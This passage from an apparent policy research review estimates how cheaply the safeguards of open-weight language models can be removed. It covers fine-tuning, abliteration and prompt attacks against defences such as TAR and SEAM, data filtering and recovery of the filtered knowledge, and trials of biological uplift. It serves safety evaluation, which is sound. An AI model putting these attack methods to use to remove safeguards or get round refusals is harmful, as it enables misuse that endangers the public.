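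Hossain and colleagues repeat this comparison but give both figures in steps, which may exaggerate the gap. At 20 examples per step, 10,000 examples make 500 steps, so developers and testers could be describing the same level of resistance. Individual cases are better evidence of a real gap. Outsiders broke TAR with a fifth of the steps its developers had originally claimed it could withstand, and broke RepNoise by repeating its developers' own test.

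Developers usually decide by convention how long a test attack runs. *Token Buncher* reports that tests with full fine-tuning typically stop after at most 250 steps, and tests with LoRA after 2,000 to 2,500. An attacker has no reason to stop there. The developer has to finish the defence before releasing the model, while the attacker can study the released model and then decide how long to train.

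Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied each of six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through them three times. They did this at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total. Every run left the model more harmful than at its release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one Llama model at the highest speed, all six defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended model.

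At 200 tokens per example, this longer attack would still take only about 11 minutes on an H100 and cost 53 cents for a model with 8 billion parameters. The general pattern had exceptions. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some models became more harmful only as they lost general ability. The researchers varied only the length of the training, so an attacker who adapted the method to each defence might do better.

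A developer's estimate of attacker effort can also leave out attacks that need fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. After abliteration, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters protected by SEAM answered 73% to 96% of harmful requests across three sets. With TAR, it answered 26% to 62%, and on one set the share rose only from 29% to 33%.

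These figures also depend on the number of attempts, because the study counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edits worked. On one set of requests, the SEAM model answered 5% with a single randomly chosen edit, 56% across 20 edits and 93% across all 96. Five edits were enough for 90% when they were chosen using a separate set of practice requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning gives an incomplete picture of tamper resistance.

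*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes that the developer protect a small part of the model, for example by encrypting or freezing it, and let users train the rest. The paper excludes any attack that removes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part, because this would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. This exclusion is legitimate as long as the developer states it, but a reader also needs to know how much more the excluded attacks cost. If an attack costs one dollar, a tenfold increase only raises that to ten dollars. On an ordinary open-weight model, an attacker can change a part that the developer had frozen.

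### Plotting risk against computation

A single budget shows only one point in an attack. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and general ability against the number of steps, and call the results cost curves. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose a similar curve that plots the share of successful attacks against FLOP. It shows how quickly risk rises with computation, and where more computation stops helping the attacker. They summarise the curve by the average computation per request at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests.

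They tried this on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using attacks that change the prompt but not the weights. One attack searches for an effective string of characters, and another applies ready-made disguises to the request. The table shows the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate on two Qwen2.5 models.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
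| Searching for a string | 2.0 × 10¹³ FLOP | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 20 times |
| Ready-made disguises | 8.2 × 10¹² FLOP | 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP | 2.8 times |

Someone who tested only the first attack might conclude that the larger model was 20 times as secure as the smaller one. An attacker would choose the second attack, which needed less than three times as much computing for the larger model. Even the highest figure in the table is only about one second of computing on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

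The shared unit also lets us compare prompt attacks with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, as much computing as about 105 requests with the first attack or 1,800 with the second. Disguising the prompts therefore takes less computing for a few questions, but more than stripping the model for thousands.

A model's resistance to attack varies with the kind of harmful request. For one safety-trained model, the computation needed varied about fivefold between kinds of request, and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment. Extra safety training increased the computation needed for some attacks and reduced it for others. A developer who published only the average would hide the subjects on which the model was easiest to attack.

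Nobody seems to have plotted such curves for stripping safeguards across many models and methods. The horizontal axis would have to include the FLOP used in failed runs, and a separate note would have to give the memory and expertise required, because a FLOP count covers neither.

### What a credible claim should report

Developers rarely publish any test of this kind. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. A useful report would give:

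- what the attacker may do to the model, and which attacks the claim leaves out;
- the budget in tokens and FLOP as well as steps, with the hardware, the price and the date of the price;
- how many runs and settings the testers tried, and the worst result as well as the average;
- the result of the same attacks on the model without the defence;
- the model's general ability before the defence, after it and after the attack;
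- what happens when the attacker spends several times the stated budget; and
- how many hours the testers worked, whether they were independent, and whether they designed attacks for this particular defence.

The testers should also check their scoring method on stripped models, since automatic counts of refusals become less reliable after editing.

For a rating like the one for safes, two outside engineers who know how the defence works might spend 40 hours and $300 of computing attacking a model with 8 billion parameters. The defence would earn the rating if, in 360 attempts, they never raised the model's harmfulness score above 0.2 without reducing its general ability by more than 10%. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested would earn that rating.

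## Does it cost more when the dangerous knowledge was never learned?

Most of the attacks described so far remove a model's refusals without adding to its knowledge. If the developer kept a subject out of the pretraining data, the attacked model will answer questions about it but often get them wrong. The attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which takes much more text and a way to check whether its answers are correct.

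### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. The researchers trained some models on ordinary text. For the others, they first removed documents on areas of biology that could be relevant to weapons.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms and keeps any document with fewer than two, as more than 90% had. A small language model then reads the others and selects which to drop. A stricter version skips the second stage and drops every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a final part with more scientific text.

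Building and running the two-stage filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the computation for training one model. It took a larger share of the GPU time, occupying 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, filtering comes to $8,500 and training to $46,000. The keyword search doesn't use GPUs, which may explain part of the difference between the shares of computation and GPU time. A developer can reuse the filtered data for several models.

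Mistakes in filtering can cost more than the filter itself. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only after a long training run, and then have to train the model again. Web text also comes in many languages, which makes filtering harder. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, but this did little measurable damage. On a broad test of general knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 45% and the filtered ones scored between 43% and 45%.

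O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of the removed subject with a standard set of multiple-choice questions. They first discarded almost a third of them because three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder version that hid the alternative answers, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

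The filter therefore worked, but the model knew little even without it. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer half of the full set of questions. The largest Llama 3 model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested scored about 85% on biology.

### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 scientific papers related to the missing subject. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They estimated that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of the defences added after pretraining but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. An attacker needs text on the right subject to restore missing knowledge, although almost any data is often enough to restore a model's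 willingness to answer.

By the standard formula, the computation for the full attack is:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier, this would take one H100 almost nine hours and cost $26. That time is calculated, but the measured time is similar. O'Brien and colleagues report 17 hours on two H200s, a related processor with more memory, apparently in total for four runs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate from this that one run takes close to 10 GPU-hours and costs about $50 at $5 per hour.

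O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant for up to 10,000 training steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that number as the most it takes to recover the filtered knowledge. In either case, filtering raised the computing cost to at least fifty times the 50 cents or less that Volkov needed to remove refusals from a model of similar size, though the sum is still small. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

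### The price of suitable text

They expect the data to be the main obstacle instead. The papers they used came from a larger research project that cost more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get expert help. Dangerous material may be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in the test, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

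The $200,000 is a poor guide to the attacker's costs, though. It also paid for expert-written test questions and material on other subjects, and the papers had already been published. Once someone has built a good dataset, others can copy it for free, just as they can copy a stripped model.

Expertise is harder to copy, because someone who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell which texts are missing or spot the retrained model's mistakes. This makes filtering most useful against attackers who have some skill with AI but none in biology.

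Filtering training data achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable unfiltered model, because stripping that model's safeguards costs less than teaching the filtered one what it never learned. Erasing concepts from image generators likewise achieved little when the original models were already public.

Data is barely an obstacle when the missing material is public and already organised. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks instead of sentences. They pretrained models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. The most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79, at $4 per H100-hour, excluding the cost of locating the data, which the researchers considered too small to count. But the models did not easily work out the missing material from other proteins, so the team suggests that restricting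 access to the most dangerous data could help.

### Larger models and later tests

Several studies from 2026 tested whether filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing individual words and phrases worked much better, lowering that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth.

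The filtered models' advantage under attack was smaller. A model trained without the medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many tokens to recover medical knowledge as one that had learned medicine and then had it suppressed after pretraining. But a model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. The tenfold advantage that the UK AI Security Institute reports from its work with O'Brien's team may therefore depend on the subject, the filter and how researchers measure recovery.

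In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. In a model with one billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed for recovery from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. O'Brien's team had tried adding documents with false information about the removed subject, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

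The largest language models in these tests come from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and left out papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in a rare programming language. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on these subjects, even after fine-tuning. But the attacker always used about half a million tokens, so the attack shrank relative to the model's training as models grew. The researchers expect a larger attack to recover part of the missing knowledge.

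The table converts these attacks into money by the same method, except that the protein figure uses the researchers' own estimate of GPU-hours.

| Study | Model size | Missing subject | Attack | Computing at $2.95 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | 305 million tokens | $26 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | 12 to 20 GPU-hours | $35 to $59 |
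| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics, rare code | 0.5 million tokens, fixed in advance | 3 cents |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 3 cents |

The amounts differ so much partly because the studies define success differently. In the medical tests, a model counts as recovered when it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does. It may get there partly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary, which probably takes much less text than learning to answer difficult questions. The defence made the attack in these tests twenty times more expensive, which is a good result, but the attack still cost only three cents.

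It is unclear how these costs would grow for a model of the size people now use. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more text to recover, and more computation per token. In the medical tests with filtering alone, the number of tokens needed hardly changed with model size. If a model with 70 billion parameters needed the same 305 million tokens as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would cost about $260. If it had been pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and needed the same share of them as the *Deep Ignorance* model did of its own pretraining data, the computing would cost about $7,200. The attacker would then also need 27 times as much text, or have to repeat the same text many more times.

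### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it from a text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. An attacker with the right documents may therefore not need to fine-tune the model, and a model with a search tool may find the documents itself.

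The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, but less so when the useful information is spread over many papers, because a model that can combine and explain them saves a beginner a lot of work.

A defence added after pretraining made the filtered models worse at using such passages. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the documents. Rathi and Radford also raise the concern that very large models might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that slip through a filter or that a search tool provides.

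### Why partial filtering may fail

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused an earlier filter for dangerous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest.

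Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. They added that attackers might not gain much from putting the biology text back either. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Halving a dataset is also much milder than trying to remove a subject, because a model trained on half of the papers in a field can still learn most of the field's main ideas.

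An experiment by Roland and colleagues supports this explanation. They labelled only half of their training data by subject, so the filter missed the unlabelled documents. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered one given 85% of the training. Their own method directs what a model learns about each subject into a separate module. The developer can remove modules before release, so a single training run can produce both a full model for trusted customers and a restricted one for the public. With the same incomplete labels, this method reduced the 85% to 60%.

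Rathi and Radford likewise found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks doubtful, but this also removes more useful text. Casper and colleagues note that companies seldom publish how much text they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or the one for gpt-oss.

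### Where filtering raises the cost most

Filtering training data should raise costs most for harms that depend on precise technical facts found in a small share of documents. The best evidence is for biology. Chemical and nuclear weapons are probably similar, though these studies tested them much less. The developer probably has to remove a broad field, because Casper and colleagues report that filtering narrower scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards.

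Filtering the training data does little against harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model can learn to write insults from very little text. The same probably applies to many scams, which mainly require fluent, deceptive writing.

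Hacking is the hardest case to judge. Attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, so removing everything useful for an attack would also make a model worse at finding and fixing security flaws. Roland and colleagues made their models worse at predicting the text of cybersecurity papers, but they didn't test whether the models were worse at breaking into computers. They warn that abilities that overlap this much may be impossible to separate by any method.

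## Does cheap removal make a biological or chemical attack easy?

A stripped model can only give its user text. Someone who wants to carry out a biological or chemical attack also has to obtain materials, do the practical work, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. Researchers often treat misuse as a chain of steps, where failure at any step can end the attempt. For example, Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss partly with a question set that covers five stages between the first idea and the release of an agent.

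| Step | What a stripped model changes |
|---|---|
| Getting a capable model | Nothing, since the original is free to download |
| Removing its safeguards | Somebody has already done this, or it costs little |
| Information | The model answers questions it would have refused |
| Materials | It can give advice but can't supply anything |
| Hands-on skill | It can explain and troubleshoot, but a person has to do the work |
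| Production | The same, and the work also takes equipment and time |
| Delivery | It can give advice |

### Two ways to count the effect

Suppose an attack would cost $100,000 in total, including $200 to strip a model's safeguards. Making removal free would save the attacker only 0.2%, so cheap removal makes little financial difference.

The result can be very different if we count people instead. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and a certain share of them gets past each step: 10% get past the model's refusals, 50% of those then find the right information, 20% obtain the materials, 5% manage the practical work and production, and 20% succeed in delivering the result. The expected number of attacks is:

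1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1

If free stripped models let everyone past the refusals, the first share rises from 10% to 100% and the expected number of attacks rises tenfold, to 1. If refusals had stopped only one person in ten, the number would rise from 0.9 to 1, or by 11%. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that the price of removal matters much less than how many people refusals were stopping.

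Even the tenfold increase is probably too high for that case. Someone who gives up when a chatbot refuses is unlikely to be good at the harder steps that follow. If the 900 newcomers were only a tenth as likely as the others to complete those steps, they would add 0.09 expected attacks, and the total would nearly double.

A capable model may also help with several later steps, such as working out why an experiment failed. If it does, those steps become easier for everyone who has the stripped model, including people whom refusals would only have delayed briefly. How much easier depends on the model.

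### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it for open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

- specify the threat;
- work out how large the risk already is without open models;
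- do the same for existing defences;
- present evidence of what releasing the weights would add;
- consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition; and
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too weak to determine the marginal risk for threats such as bioweapons. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies covered different steps of the analysis and made different assumptions. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

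How much a stripped model appears to help someone depends on what it is compared with. It might add a good deal to what they could do with a search engine, less if they can trick a closed model into answering, and almost nothing if they already have another stripped model of similar ability.

How often the original model refuses also matters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, covers tests of 13 open models on 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Three refused between 61% and 77% of the requests, and the other ten, including Kimi K3, refused at most 36%. Someone using one of those ten would get an attempted answer to most such requests without removing any safeguards. The test counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it was wrong or incomplete, so it doesn't show how much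 the answers would help.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether a model helps with laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to have internet access but no AI, and the other 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

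The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to pick their materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the separate safety filters that companies normally add. In this respect the participants were in a similar position to someone with a stripped model, although the trial used closed models that were among the best available at the time.

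| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main measure could easily have been due to chance. Among the people who attended regularly, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant, and participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

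Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly, made no difference or helped them substantially. If AI made the practical step in the invented chain 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of attacks would rise by the same factor.

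The main result does not rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The trial also left out some of the work a real attack would require. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. Both made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But the participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, while an attacker could take much longer.

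### Why the models helped so little

The trial included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Yet novices who could use o3 and several other leading models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them.

This may be partly because experts write the questions in such tests, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a lack of practice with AI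 doesn't obviously explain the result.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what went wrong in the DNA task. Before starting lab work, the participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which a model could in principle do entirely on a computer.

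Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of those who could have succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Twelve successes out of 56 is only 21%, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and later used the wrong ones.

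If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a generous estimate, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been better at the practical work. It covers only one task and only the participants who had AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect later trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable, but a better plan doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models yet. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

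### Open models now outscore experts

Many models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards now beat experts on written tests. Reflection AI gave its 13 open models four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

| Subject of the test | Human experts | Beam | Best open model |
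|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

Except in virology, the expert figure is higher than the typical expert's score. On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%. The experts answered questions selected to match their own fields, so the comparison is fair to them in that respect. But it covers only answers to written questions, not laboratory work.

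Models also do well on longer tasks that require only a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading agents matched or exceeded human experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues estimated a much smaller improvement, 1.42-fold, for laboratory tasks, although both studies used models from about the same period. One study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured success at practical work, but the gap suggests that much of the benefit disappears in the laboratory.

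*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift. Several found no significant uplift, including a 2024 trial with 30 experts. Two laboratory pilots had only eight and ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A controlled trial of two Anthropic models found uplift of 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with the more capable Opus 4, which is consistent with uplift growing with the model's ability.

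A model's good scores on written tests don't make it easy for a beginner to write a good plan with it. Reflection AI gave 20 people with no scientific background five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

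Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support such a strong conclusion, because it had only 20 participants and no group without AI. Its description also doesn't mention removing safeguards, so refusals may explain some of the zeros, and a stripped model could have led to higher scores. A median of zero is also not very reassuring if one person in ten can write a partly successful plan in an afternoon.

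### OpenAI's worst-case test

Most of these studies do not show how dangerous a model could become if a skilled attacker tried to improve it. Wallace and colleagues tested this in 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch.

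The researchers first removed the refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with harmful requests. They needed only minor adjustments to the training settings. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same.

Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology. They trained it to use a web browser, and combined public biology questions with OpenAI's own datasets and a new set of laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this data. They ran the training with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

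The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer any of them. After the training, it beat the expert score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created data specifically to improve this skill.

They compared the trained gpt-oss model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse. The gpt-oss model scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two were about equal across SecureBio's tests. The gpt-oss model was generally more capable than other open models, but usually by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, for example, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a web browser.

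OpenAI classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the trained model did not reach this level. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

In the study, removing refusals took little work, but to draw out the model's full ability the researchers planned around a hypothetical attacker whose budget could exceed $1 million. At the November 2026 rate, $1 million would pay for about 340,000 H100-hours, whereas Volkov needed five minutes on an older processor to strip a small model. The paper doesn't report what the training actually cost.

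The extra effort may also have added less capability than one would expect from the budget. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the web browser. An attacker could add a browsing tool without OpenAI's datasets or training software, though probably with worse results than the researchers got by training the model to use it. For biology, a model with internet access whose safeguards were removed cheaply might therefore come fairly close to the worst case that OpenAI measured.

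The comparison with other open models has a weakness too, which the researchers acknowledge. They didn't give those models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was, and the existing risk look smaller.

### When every release adds only a little

A developer can use marginal risk to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous if it were the only one of its kind. If an attacker can easily get a stronger model such as Kimi K3, withholding a weaker one achieves little. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited" partly because comparable models were already available.

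Each release becomes part of the comparison for the next, so small increases can add up. If ten successive models each raise the available capability by 5%, every developer can truthfully call the increase small, but together they raise capability by 63%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison made at release can't show how much harm will follow, because other people may fine-tune the model later. They propose agreeing in advance on which changes would trigger a new evaluation.

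If a developer compares a new model that still has its refusals with an older model that has been stripped, the new one may look safe because it refuses. The relevant comparison is between stripped versions of both, since an attacker will use whichever is more helpful.

### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection AI tested its 13 models on 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the same collection that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure dangerous knowledge. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Beam scored 62.4%, which Reflection AI considers the level of general, publicly available science.

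The questions leave out the most sensitive information, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can help someone complete a multi-step project. None of the trials described above had people do chemical work in a laboratory. The laboratory results for biology may not apply to chemistry, because the two kinds of work require different skills and materials.

A chemical attack is probably also prone to fail at different steps from a biological one. A chemical doesn't multiply as an infection can, so the harm depends more directly on how much the attacker can make and deliver. Making and delivering it requires materials, equipment and safe handling, which a model can't supply. A model's advice could still save an attacker time or prevent a mistake, but nobody seems to have measured how much it would help.

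### Is the missing part skill or knowledge?

People who doubt that stripped models make an attack much easier usually point to the need for materials and practical skill. In 2014, before AI chatbots were widely used, the paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* called it a myth that the growth of amateur biology could provide terrorists with the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. The trial by Hong and colleagues also supports the doubters' view, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with free materials, a proper laboratory and more than 150 hours to work in.

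In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue instead that people overestimate how hard the practical work is. They distinguish basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that carrying out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks or months to learn. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence.

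The trial fits parts of both arguments. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks within eight weeks. In the DNA task, many failures began with a wrong choice that a better model could have corrected. So some failures that seemed to come from a lack of practical skill came from a lack of knowledge, which models are increasingly able to supply.

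The practical barrier is therefore weaker than the main result suggests, but it still exists. Even with a model that can correct a plan in seconds, a person still needs weeks of practice, a place to work and materials that a supplier may refuse to sell. Tests of models measure little of this. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

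Automated laboratories could eventually take over some of the manual work too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The test was simulated and used harmless organisms, so it can't show whether the model could run a real laboratory. An attacker would also need access to the equipment.

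*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than the complete beginners on whom much of the research concentrates, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also have some of the practical skills that the novices lacked. There are far fewer such people, but each has a better chance of completing the later steps.

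For a beginner with no laboratory, removing a model's refusals helps with only one of many steps, and the later steps will probably stop them. Removal could matter more for someone with training, equipment and materials, because expert advice may be the main thing they lack. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using its Claude model for risky biology research and blocked them. Anthropic could not have done this if the scientists had been running a stripped open-weight model on their own computers.

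## Where is the safeguard most of the barrier?

Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and weeks of practice after a model has answered. Hacking, fraud and planning violence depend more on text or code, which a model can supply in full, so its refusals could be a larger part of what stops an attacker. That depends on how much work remains after the model complies, and on whether the attacker has to strip a model's safeguards to get that help.

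### Hacking requests that models don't refuse

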